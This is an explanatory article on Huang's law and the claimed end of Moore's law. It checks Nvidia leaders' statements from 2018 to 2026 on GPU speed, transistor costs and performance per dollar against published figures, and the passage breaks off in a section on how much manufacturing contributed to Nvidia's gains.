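# Huang's law and the end of Moore's law: what Nvidia's leaders claim about chip progress, 2018 to 2026

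## Moore's law and Huang's 2018 claim of a faster one

Huang's law is the claim that the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), especially on artificial intelligence (AI), grows much faster than Moore's law implies. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, and it is now the main hardware for AI. The law is named after Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who spoke of a "new law" at a company conference in March 2018. Moore's law, which is half a century older, is the observation that the number of transistors (the microscopic switches that make up digital circuits) on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.

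Moore's law is hard to compare with Huang's claim because Moore counted transistors, while Huang measured how fast a program runs. A program can run faster because the chip has more transistors, because designers arranged them better, because someone rewrote the software, or because the buyer paid for more chips.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO says Moore’s Law is dead and GPUs will replace CPUs* recounts that he later slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. He made that revision in 1975. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, quotes Moore describing the law as a statement about economics. It summarizes the law, which makes no claim about speed, as a cycle in which better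 chips find a bigger market, the market pays for research and better factories, and those produce better chips.

For thirty years, more transistors generally meant faster computers because of a second regularity. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k. Its capacitance (the charge needed per volt) falls by a factor of k, and it switches k times faster. Power is roughly capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so each transistor uses (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² as much power as before. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each switching 40% faster, and ran no hotter.

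Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when off, and they leak more as the voltage drops, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. Heat then became the limit, as Nvidia's *Heeding Huang’s Law* also explains. In a chart from one of its keynote presentations, Nvidia put the growth of single-threaded performance, the speed of a program that does one thing after another, at 1.5 times a year in the decades before the slowdown and 1.1 times a year afterwards. Energy efficiency slowed less. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, reported that peak efficiency had doubled every 2.7 years since 2000. Transistor counts held up longest, but Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, shows with data through 2025 that the count on central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips in every computer)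 is falling behind the Moore's law trend.

GPUs were less affected by this. Drawing a picture means doing the same calculation independently for many pixels, so a designer can use extra transistors to add arithmetic units without raising the clock speed. Nvidia's GTX 580, a gaming card of 2010, had 512 units running at about 1.5 GHz. The V100, its data-centre chip of 2017, had 5,120, according to slides by an Nvidia sales manager, Benami (2018), and its clock was no faster. Nvidia was also freer than a CPU maker to redesign its chips. Ian Buck, who ran its accelerated computing business, told reporters in 2018 that the company was not afraid to change its architectures and instruction sets (BigDATAwire, *Nvidia Riding High as GPU Workloads and Capabilities Soar*, 2018).

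### Accelerated computing and its limit

Accelerated computing means moving the heavy part of a program from a general-purpose processor to a specialised one, with software written for it. In a picture Nvidia uses to explain the idea, 5% of the code, measured in lines rather than running time, goes to the GPU and the rest stays on the CPU. The method is useful when a few inner loops take up nearly all of the running time, as they do in many scientific programs.

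The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the argument for the limit in 1967. Let p be the share of the original running time that moves to the GPU, and s the speed-up of that part. The remaining 1 − p takes as long as it ever did, so the speed-up of the whole program is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the code that takes 95% of a program's running time moves to the GPU and runs 25 times faster, the new running time is 0.05 + 0.038 = 0.088 of the old, and the whole program runs about 11 times faster. The remaining code now takes more than half of the running time. Even with an infinitely fast GPU, the program would run only 20 times faster than it did originally.

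This is one reason why the speedup from a GPU varies between programs. Nvidia (2024) listed gains for one of its A100 chips over a pair of CPUs ranging from 4 times for Relion, a program for electron microscopy, to 39 times for Amber, which simulates molecules. By Amdahl's formula, a 39-fold gain requires moving at least 97% of the running time to the GPU.

### The 2018 keynote

Huang had been arguing for some time that GPUs were improving faster than Moore's law. In an earlier post, Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, he put the gain in training neural networks at 50 times in three years, from better chips, compilers and algorithms together. He made the claim people remember on 27 March 2018, at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference (GTC) in San Jose. In *GTC 2018 Keynote*, Huang (2018) said that GPUs ran molecular dynamics simulations, which compute how atoms move, 25 times faster than five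 years before, where Moore's law would have given ten times. "There's a new law going on," he said, according to The Chip Letter's transcript, calling it a supercharged law.

A gain of 25 times in five years is 1.9 times a year, or a doubling every 13 months. Huang's figure for Moore's law, ten times in five years, is a doubling every 18 months, which is the popular version of the law. Moore's own version, a doubling every two years, gives only 5.7 times in five years, so Huang used a faster pace for Moore's law than he had to.

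Other Nvidia figures from the same period were lower than Huang's. Just before the keynote, Buck told reporters the rate was 1.7 times a year. He also cited the GPU's lead over a comparable CPU server, which had grown from 4 times in 2006 to 20 times. That lead grew by only 1.14 times a year, so Buck's rate would be right only if CPU servers also improved by about 1.5 times a year. In the chart with the slowing CPU line, Nvidia showed GPU computing growing at 1.5 times a year, which over five years yields less than the tenfold gain Huang credited to Moore's law.

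| Claim | Gain in five years | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, loosely read as speed doubling every two years | 5.7x | 1.41x | 24 months |
| GPU computing in Nvidia's trend chart | 7.6x | 1.5x | 21 months |
| Moore's law as Huang stated it | 10x | 1.58x | 18 months |
| GPUs according to Buck | 14x | 1.7x | 16 months |
| GPUs according to Huang | 25x | 1.9x | 13 months |

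Huang's figure of 25 times appears to come from a chart that Nvidia reprinted in its summary of the conference. The chart is based on measurements of eight scientific programs. Three of them (Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD) do molecular dynamics, and the others cover subjects such as particle physics and earthquake waves. According to Benami's copy, the chart starts with a server that has an M2090 card and version 5.0 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and ends with one that has a V100, CUDA 9.0, a newer operating system and newer mathematical libraries.

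Nvidia launched the M2090 in 2011 and the V100 in 2017. A 25-fold gain over those six years is 1.7 times a year, which is Buck's rate. The software also changed between the two. On 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific work needs, the V100's peak speed is about 12 times that of the M2090. The remaining factor of two must have come from something else, whether faster memory, better libraries, or conceivably more cards in the server.

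A later Nvidia chart makes it possible to roughly separate the gains from chips and from software. Huang (2021) showed a similar mix of programs, with some AI software added, that took 100 hours on the P100 chip in 2016 and 8 hours on the A100 in 2021, a gain of about 13 times. The time fell from 42 hours to 27 on the V100 between 2017 and 2019, and from 11 hours to 8 on the A100 within a year. Together, these two improvements on unchanged chips amount to a gain of about 2.1 times. The two changes of chip account for about 5.8 times, which includes the effect of any new software that arrived in the same year as each new chip. Doubling every two years would have given a gain of 5.7 times over the five years.

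### AlexNet in 18 minutes

Huang's second example came from AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student in Toronto, trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Training took six days on two GTX 580 cards. BigDATAwire's *Reporter’s Notebook* (2018) quotes Huang as saying that the same job now took 18 minutes, "500 times faster". The machine was the DGX-2, a server that Nvidia unveiled at the conference, as noted in Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018), which expressed some scepticism about the many figures presented.

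Six days is 8,640 minutes, so the exact ratio is 480. But the DGX-2 has 16 V100 chips, eight times as many GPUs as the two Krizhevsky used, so the speedup per GPU is about 60 times. This may slightly understate the V100's gain, since 16 chips together rarely do 16 times the work of one. Over five and a half years, a 60-fold speedup still works out to slightly more than doubling every year, which is a faster rate than that of the molecular simulations.

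Faster 32-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of ten in the 60-fold speedup. The V100 peaks at 15.7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and the GTX 580 at about 1.6 trillion. The cards launched six and a half years apart, so this is a doubling every two years, no faster than Moore's law in its loose form. The remaining factor of six has to come from software and from features that the older card lacked. The V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers in one go, which raise its peak to 125 trillion operations a second. It also had faster memory, and Nvidia and AI software developers had spent those years tuning their code.

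Another of Benami's slides, which Nvidia headed "10X in 6 months", shows the training time of the translation system FAIRSEQ falling from 15 days to a day and a half. Both machines used the V100 chip, but the newer one had twice as many, with more memory on each and faster links between them, and it ran newer versions of nearly every piece of software. People training the system got the full speedup, but it doesn't measure how fast chips improved.

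### The name, and an early objection

Tekla Perry, not Huang himself, named Huang's law, in an article headed "Move Over, Moore's Law: Make Way for Huang's Law" in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. Perry's summary on the discussion site Slashdot, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (2018), reported Huang's view that it was time to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory technology and algorithms, not just circuits on a chip. Within days, Ramsundar's *The Advent of Huang's Law* (2018) adopted the name and observed that old AI code tended to get faster by itself as Nvidia and Google updated the software it ran on.

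Readers who replied to Perry quickly found weak points. One remarked that the DGX-2 was 500 times faster than two GTX 580s and also 500 times more expensive. The price figure was close, since the server cost $399,000 and the two cards about $1,000 when new, a ratio of about 400. Training speed per dollar had therefore improved by perhaps a fifth. This comparison is harsh on the DGX-2, because its price covers a whole server, while the price of Krizhevsky's cards excludes the computer they needed. Another reader compared transistor counts, the subject of Moore's law, and found that Nvidia's GTX 1070 had only about twice as many as the GTX 770, released three years earlier in 2013.

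The name "Huang's law" reached a wider public in September 2020 through Christopher Mims's *Wall Street Journal* column "Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law, and Explains Why Nvidia Wants Arm". Some outlets credited Mims with coining it, including HotHardware in "Advancing AI And 'Huang's Law' Could Be Why NVIDIA Moved To Acquire Arm". Nvidia credits *Spectrum* in a blog post that TechPowerUp republished.

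Mims also shifted the law's focus from scientific simulation, the source of Huang's headline figure, to the chips that power AI. He defined the law as a more than twofold gain every two years. In his column, as quoted by The Chip Letter, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the gain on an important class of AI calculations at 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020, or 2.2 times a year. Doubling every two years would have produced a gain of about 13 times over the same period, so chips could meet Mims's definition while improving far more slowly than Dally reported.

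Joel Hruska replied in *ExtremeTech* three days later, under the headline "There's No Such Thing as 'Huang's Law,' Despite Nvidia's AI Lead". His main objection was that the gains could not exist without Moore's law. This seems half right to me, judging by the chips in Huang's own example. The V100 has 21 billion transistors and the GTX 580 had 3 billion, and without the extra transistors there would have been no room for tensor cores.

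But the amount of work done rose 60-fold with only seven times as many transistors. Dally later attributed a factor of only about 2.5 in a thousandfold gain to better manufacturing.

Hruska also thought the record was too short, at three or four years, or eight by Dally's count. The Chip Letter answers that the data now cover eleven years. The longer record helps, but Huang and Mims described gains that Nvidia had already made, whereas Moore published a forecast that the industry then planned its factories around.

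Hruska's remaining doubt was whether the pace could last once chip designers had made the easiest improvements. The Chip Letter largely accepts this doubt, because designers who have already cut numbers from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 cannot halve them many more times. It proposes a weaker law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law predicts but by less each year. Hruska suggested waiting a decade, since if Huang's law was real in 2020, it would still be real in 2030.

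## "Moore's law is dead": the 2022 remarks and the cost of computing

In September 2022 Huang shifted his argument about Moore's law from speed to cost. Nvidia had just announced its RTX 40 gaming cards at $899, $1,199 and $1,599. Digital Trends' *Nvidia says falling GPU prices are 'a story of the past'* reports that Gordon Ung of PC World asked Huang about complaints over these prices at a press session soon afterwards. "Moore's law is dead," Huang answered. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO proclaims 'Moore's law is dead' over RTX 40-series GPU pricing* has a fuller quotation, in which he said buyers could no longer expect performance per dollar to double every 18 months. He blamed the price of wafers, the discs of silicon that factories cut into chips.

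Huang had said before 2022 that Moore's law was dead, but for other reasons. He said it at the 2017 Computex trade show in Taipei, and Patterson (2017), in *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead*, called him the first head of a major chip company to do so. Huang argued there that CPU designers were running out of ways to turn extra transistors into speed. In Beijing that September, PC Gamer reported, he said that the number of transistors on CPUs was growing by 50% a year but performance by only 10%. Growth of 50% a year is a doubling every 20 months, so by Huang's own figures Moore's law still held, if read strictly as a claim about transistor counts. At the CES trade show in January 2019, he said that Moore's law "isn't possible anymore". According to PhoneArena's *NVIDIA executive says rule of thumb related to chip performance is dead*, he said that gains had slowed from tenfold in five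 years to twofold in ten.

The phrase therefore covers at least three claims: that transistor counts have stopped doubling every two years, that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, and that computing has stopped getting cheaper.

### Transistor counts

The RTX 40 cards were poor evidence that transistor counts had stalled. The RTX 4090's chip has 76 billion transistors, according to Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, compared with 28 billion in the chip of the 2020 RTX 3090. Part of this 2.7-fold jump was a one-off, because Nvidia skipped a generation when it moved from a Samsung process of the 10 nm class to a 5 nm class process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest contract chipmaker. NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) lists 92 billion transistors for the next top gaming chip, only 21% more. From 2020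 to 2025 the count doubled about every two and a half years.

Other evidence also points to a slowdown but not a stop. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, said that density was still rising but no longer doubled within 18 to 24 months (Lien and Ke, 2017, *Moore's Law no longer valid, says Morris Chang*). *BEYOND MOORES LAW*, a *Maximum PC* article on Magzter, found no slowdown in the transistor counts of leading chips, though Koomey's later data show CPUs falling behind the trend.

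Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, replied within a week. "Moore's Law is alive and well," he told Intel's developer conference on 27 September (Schultz, 2022). He had used the same words a month earlier on a slide at the Hot Chips conference, where he set a goal of going from 100 billion transistors to a trillion by 2030 (Gelsinger, 2022). A tenfold increase in eight years would mean doubling every 2.4 years. TechPowerUp's *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table* (2022) reported that the goal would take a decade, which would mean doubling every three years. Both rates are slower than Moore's law, under which transistor counts double every two years.

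Gelsinger also counted transistors per package, and a package can hold several chips. Nvidia later began combining chips too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's chips had grown close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia therefore joined two large chips together for its 2024 Blackwell generation. This doubles the number of transistors, but also the amount of silicon Nvidia has to pay for.

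### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. For decades, each new process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, fitted far more transistors on a wafer and raised its price only a little. TSMC does not publish its prices, so the figures for recent nodes are outsiders' estimates. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004 and $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014. The price then rose to $10,000 for 7 nm in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nm in 2020.

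CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled what this does to a large chip. It estimated the cost of a 7 nm wafer at $9,346 and a 5 nm wafer at $16,988, a rise of 82%. The same circuit is smaller at 5 nm, so the wafer holds about 78% more copies. The two effects nearly cancel, so the chip costs $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm.

Estimates differ on when the cost per transistor stopped falling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Google's Milind Shah found that it stopped at 28 nm, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a chip company, had reached the same conclusion in 2014. Huang put the change later, saying in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* (2022) that the curve of density against cost had "turned down" at around 7 nm.

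Nvidia's own chips fit Huang's date somewhat better. The GTX 780, a 28 nm card from 2013, has about 12.6 million transistors per square millimetre, and the RTX 4090 has about 125 million. If density rose tenfold while wafers became 5.3 times as expensive, the cost per transistor roughly halved in nine years, ignoring defects and inflation. Doubling the number of transistors every two years at a constant price would have cut the cost per transistor about 25-fold.

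Later estimates show costs rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, from the analysts at Creative Strategies, puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 on TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 on its coming 1.6 nm node. Design & Reuse, an industry website, reported that 3 nm wafers cost about $20,000 and expected 2 nm wafers to cost over 50% more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, rejects the $20,000 figure but still estimates that a common version of 3 nm costs about 35% more than 5 nm. Huang was therefore broadly right about cost per transistor, and the trend he described had begun years before the RTX 40 cards.

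### Wafers or margins

Many buyers saw the remark as an excuse. Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* argued that Huang had used a law about transistor counts to justify higher prices, and that both companies took whichever side helped their business. The first argument is weak, since Moore himself treated the law as a statement about economics. The second is more serious, because Intel was trying to win manufacturing customers and Nvidia had unsold RTX 30 cards, which would look cheaper beside expensive new ones.

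By a rough calculation, wafer costs can explain the RTX 4090's price rise, as Huang argued. The card's chip is almost exactly the size of CSET's 5 nm chip, so it would cost about $240. The RTX 3090's chip would cost about $90 at HWCooling's figure of $6,000 for a 10 nm wafer. Silicon therefore added around $150 to the card's cost, while its launch price rose by about $100, or 7%, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO*.

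Higher chip costs do not explain the RTX 4080's price increase. The 16 GB version has a much smaller chip than the RTX 3080, 379 square millimetres against 628, and on the same assumptions the chip would cost about $60 more. Nvidia raised the card's price by $500, from $699 to $1,199. It also announced a 12 GB version at $899, but withdrew it in October 2022, before it went on sale, after complaints that it was too weak to be called a 4080. In January 2023 Nvidia released a card with the same chip as the RTX 4070 Ti, priced at $799.

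Wafers matter even less to the price of data-centre chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the B200, a Blackwell chip for AI, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000 (*NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). The two pieces of silicon that do the computing account for only $900 of the production cost. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices, the B200 would cost Nvidia $900 more to make, or about 3% of the selling price. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the gross margin on the H100, from the previous generation, above 85% and attributed it to Nvidia's lead over its competitors.

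Huang defended TSMC against the charge of profiteering. He told HotHardware that chips now go through so many manufacturing steps that a wafer spends about four months in the factory. He also said moving from Samsung to TSMC had brought a gain of about 15% and raised costs by more than that. The 15% cannot refer to density, which rose 2.7-fold, so he presumably meant speed or power.

### Performance per dollar

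Digital Trends reports that Huang said in the same press session that performance at a given price had become "monumentally better". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that performance per dollar had stopped doubling. PC Gamer lists the specifications needed to check what he said. Each core of an Nvidia card can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the card's peak speed is twice the number of cores times the clock rate.

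| Card | Launch price | Peak 32-bit operations per second | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, 10 GB (2020) | $699 | 29.8 trillion | 43 billion |
| RTX 4080, 12 GB (2022) | $899 | 40.1 trillion | 45 billion |
| RTX 4080, 16 GB (2022) | $1,199 | 48.8 trillion | 41 billion |
| RTX 3090 Ti (early 2022) | $1,999 | 40.0 trillion | 20 billion |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 82.6 trillion | 52 billion |

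The RTX 4080 offered no more arithmetic per dollar than buyers could get two years earlier. The RTX 4090 more than doubled arithmetic per dollar, even compared with the original RTX 3090 from 2020. Intel's Arc A770, which started at $329, offered about as much per dollar as the RTX 4090, though in games it competed only with Nvidia's mid-range cards. "Gamers have been losing," Gelsinger said when he announced it. TSMC, rather than Intel's own factories, made the chip on an older, cheaper node.

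Huang's solution to the cost problem was to have the card calculate less. With DLSS 3, a feature of the RTX 40 cards, a neural network fills in seven of every eight pixels. Huang told HotHardware that this multiplied throughput by eight and more than made up for the weakness of Moore's law. However, his factor of eight is a count of pixels, and a pixel the network generates is not equivalent to one the card computes in full.

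The trend in price is clearer over many years than over two generations of gaming cards. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that researchers used in machine learning, it had doubled every 2.07 years, though the difference was not statistically significant. Computing was getting steadily cheaper, but speed per dollar took longer to double than the 18 months Huang mentioned. It also grew much more slowly than Huang's 2018 claim for speed, which amounts to a doubling every 13 months.

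A newer series from Epoch AI covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Their performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). That is a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), and the pace that Huang had pronounced "completely over" falls within that range. Until mid-2024, growth was only 6% a year, so his remark would have looked right to anyone buying AI chips. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

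These figures depend on how Epoch AI measures performance. It uses bit-operations, which are a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600 trillion, and so does one that does 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips have moved to ever shorter numbers, and doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's score.

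Epoch AI's longest comparison is between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, a Blackwell chip of 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Shorter numbers still contribute a little to this gain. The GB300 can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so its score is 50% higher at 4 bits. The factor of 200 matches the 4-bit score. At 8 bits, the GB300 would be about 130 times as fast as the P100 and deliver 24 times the performance per dollar.

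Epoch AI also weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, dividing the total performance of all the chips sold each quarter by their total price. Without the weights, a chip that few people bought would count as much as the one that filled most data centres. Google's TPU v6e, for example, delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 at the end of 2025, but it accounted for under 3% of spending. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which also makes it look cheaper than a chip with Nvidia's margin. The H20, a weakened chip for China, gave roughly a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, but buyers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024. The weighted average is the right measure of what computing cost the industry, but it changes when buyers switch chips as well as when chips improve.

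Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses a stricter measure. It counts only 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) on GPUs for AI, leaving out the shorter formats that modern training relies on, which greatly reduces the measured gain. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 does about 80 trillion ordinary FP32 operations a second, some eight times as many as the P100. But it costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.5 times in nine years. That gives buyers who need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic from a data-centre chip good reason to agree with Huang, but not those training language models, which tolerate shorter formats.

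Computing can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because chip speed rises faster than chip prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every five years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, a chip released five years later costs twice as much but is 11 times as fast, so a dollar buys 5.7 times as much computing, which is a doubling every two years. This growth could continue after transistors stopped getting cheaper because designers got more calculations out of each transistor, especially by adding tensor cores and using numbers with fewer bits.

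### Rising prices in 2026

By 2026, prices were rising for some hardware that had not changed. In a keynote on 16 March, Huang said that the price of renting Ampere chips in the cloud was rising, six years after Nvidia first shipped them (NVIDIA, 2026). He again described Moore's law as a steady fall in the cost of computing, and said that it had "run out of steam". In *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang*, published in August, Wilson (2026) returned to the 2022 remark and reported that graphics card prices were rising as demand for AI grew.

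Epoch AI's series would not show either rise, because it ends in 2025 and covers purchases of AI chips, not rents or gaming cards. By its figures, a dollar spent on GB300s at the end of 2025 bought 3.7 times as much performance as a dollar spent in early 2023 on A100s, the main Ampere chip. Better new chips would normally push down the rent on old ones. Huang attributed the rise in rents to Nvidia's continuing software updates and to the ability of Ampere chips to run almost anything. This may be part of the reason, since a customer who pays more per hour may also get more done in that hour. But a shortage of computing would also raise rents. The price of new wafers cannot be the direct cause, because TSMC made those chips years ago.

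## Bill Dally's 2023 account of a thousandfold gain

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke the company's gains down by cause in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, his keynote at the Hot Chips conference on 29 August 2023. He showed a thousandfold rise in peak speed across seven chips in ten years for inference, which means running a trained AI model to get answers. The 317-fold gain that Mims reported in 2020 covers the same series up to the A100.

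A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year, which is how Dally described it six days earlier in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (2023), a talk for the US defence research agency DARPA.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | What Dally counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | – | 32-bit floating point (FP32) |
| M40 (2015) | 6.84 | 1.7x | FP32, with more cores and a faster clock |
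| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 3.1x | 16-bit floating point (FP16) |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 5.9x | FP16 on the first tensor cores |
| Q8000 (2018) | 261 | 2.1x | 8-bit integers (INT8) on tensor cores |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 4.8x | INT8 with sparsity |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 3.2x | INT8 or 8-bit floating point (FP8) with sparsity |

Dally labelled the vertical axis "Int 8 TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second on 8-bit integers, but the first four figures are for longer numbers. This is defensible, because a chip with no circuits for short numbers gains little from using them. Still, the chart shows each chip's speed in its own best format, so it does not compare them all on the same calculation.

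The last two figures also depend on structured sparsity, which means setting two of every four weights to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. Without it, the A100 reaches 624 and the H100 about 2,000, and the gain over the decade is 500-fold.

Dally gave four factors: 16 for number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions, 2.5 for the move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing, and 2 for sparsity. He marked each as approximate, yet they multiply to exactly 1,000. He may have obtained the 12.5 by dividing 1,000 by the other three.

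### Shorter numbers

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying numbers and adding the results. To multiply two numbers, a chip multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, as long multiplication does with digits. Multiplying two 32-bit integers therefore takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while two 8-bit integers need only 64. As Dally (2026) explained in Singapore in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, cutting the length to a quarter cuts the work to a sixteenth.

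The energy figures on his Hot Chips slides, which are for an older 45 nm process, agree with this rule. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. An FP32 multiply-add takes 4.6 picojoules, while multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes 0.3. In both comparisons, the first operation takes about 15 times as much energy as the second.

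Dally's factor of 16 is a saving in arithmetic circuitry. The matching gain in speed is only 4, because each halving of the numbers' length only doubles the speed. In his own series, the P100 is twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and the change to 8 bits on the Q8000 doubled the speed again. Similarly, the H100 does about 1,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe this doubling as the usual pattern. One likely reason is that the multiplier shrinks with the square of the length, while the wires and registers that supply it shrink only in proportion to the length.

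### Complex instructions

A complex instruction is one command that makes the chip do many multiplications and additions. This saves energy because the chip uses the same energy to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it works on, however much arithmetic follows. Dally put this overhead at 30 picojoules.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead on Dally's slide | Overhead as share of total energy |
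|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA, a single 16-bit multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 2000% | 95% |
| HDP4A, a short dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| HMMA, a product of 4 × 4 matrices in 16 bits | 64 | 110 pJ | 22% | 21% |
| IMMA, a matrix product in 8-bit integers | not listed | 160 pJ | 16% | 16% |

To get his percentages, Dally divided the overhead by the energy of the arithmetic for the two small instructions, but apparently by the total energy for the matrix instructions. The last column uses the total for all of them. The improvement is still large, with overhead falling from almost all of the energy to about a fifth or less.

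The table can also be used to check the factor of 12.5. Doing 64 multiply-adds one at a time takes 64 × 31.5 = 2,016 picojoules, while a single matrix instruction that does all 64 uses 140, about 14 times less. Nvidia cannot repeat this gain. In Singapore, Dally put the overhead on current chips at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

The gains from number formats and instructions depend on each other more than Dally's list suggests. On a chip like the K20X, one FP32 multiply-add uses about 34.6 picojoules, including overhead. Switching to 8-bit numbers alone would reduce this to about 30.3, a saving of 12%, or somewhat more if shorter numbers also take less energy to collect. Short numbers saved a large share of the energy only after matrix instructions had removed most of the overhead.

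### Speed at a fixed precision

Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the improvement is 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31 times in ten years. That is a doubling every two years, the same pace as the loose version of Moore's law.

Nvidia's specifications allow a more direct test, in which the thousandfold gain is split by peak speed instead of by Dally's factors. In Epoch AI's data, the K20X does 3.9 trillion FP32 operations a second and the H100 does 67 trillion on its ordinary cores, a gain of 17 times. The H100's tensor cores do about 490 trillion in TF32, a 19-bit format that Nvidia offers as a substitute for FP32, so the gain with tensor cores is about 126 times.

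| Part of the gain | Dally's factor | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (Dally), or ordinary FP32 speed (peaks) | 2.5x | 17x |
| Complex instructions (Dally), or the step from ordinary FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores (peaks) | 12.5x | 7.4x |
| Shorter numbers (Dally), or the step from TF32 to 8 bits (peaks) | 16x | 4x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | about 1,000x |

The peak speeds do not separate the causes cleanly either. TF32 is already a shortened format, and the gain in ordinary FP32 includes better design and a bigger, hotter chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) points out that the H100 is 30 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32 both because the numbers are shorter and because Nvidia optimized the chip for shorter formats.

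Independent estimates of the trend also differ depending on whether they include tensor cores. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, or 22 times in ten years. Most of the speeds behind that estimate exclude tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speeds for every chip that has them, and found a doubling time of 1.43 years, or about 127 times in ten years. They argue that tensor cores and ordinary cores belong in one trend because they compete for space on the chip. They also cover only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while Epoch AI's database includes chips from AMD, Google and others.

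The faster trend is the better guide for AI, because neural networks consist mostly of matrix products, which tensor cores speed up without any further loss of precision. That trend does include one change of format, since Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for chips that had no FP16 hardware. Programs that cannot use tensor cores have sped up at roughly the pace Rahman found. Neither trend comes close to doubling every year. Doubling every year also required shorter numbers and sparsity, and Del Sozzo and colleagues share The Chip Letter's doubt that number formats can keep getting shorter.

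### How much manufacturing contributed

Hruska had objected in 2020 that Nvidia's gains depended on Moore's law, and Dally's factor of 2.5 looks small compared with the change in the chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the K20X has 7.1 billion transistors on 561 square millimetres and draws up to 235 watts, while the H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres and draws up to 700 watts. The H100 therefore has 11 times as many transistors, nearly 8 times the transistor density and 3 times the maximum power draw.

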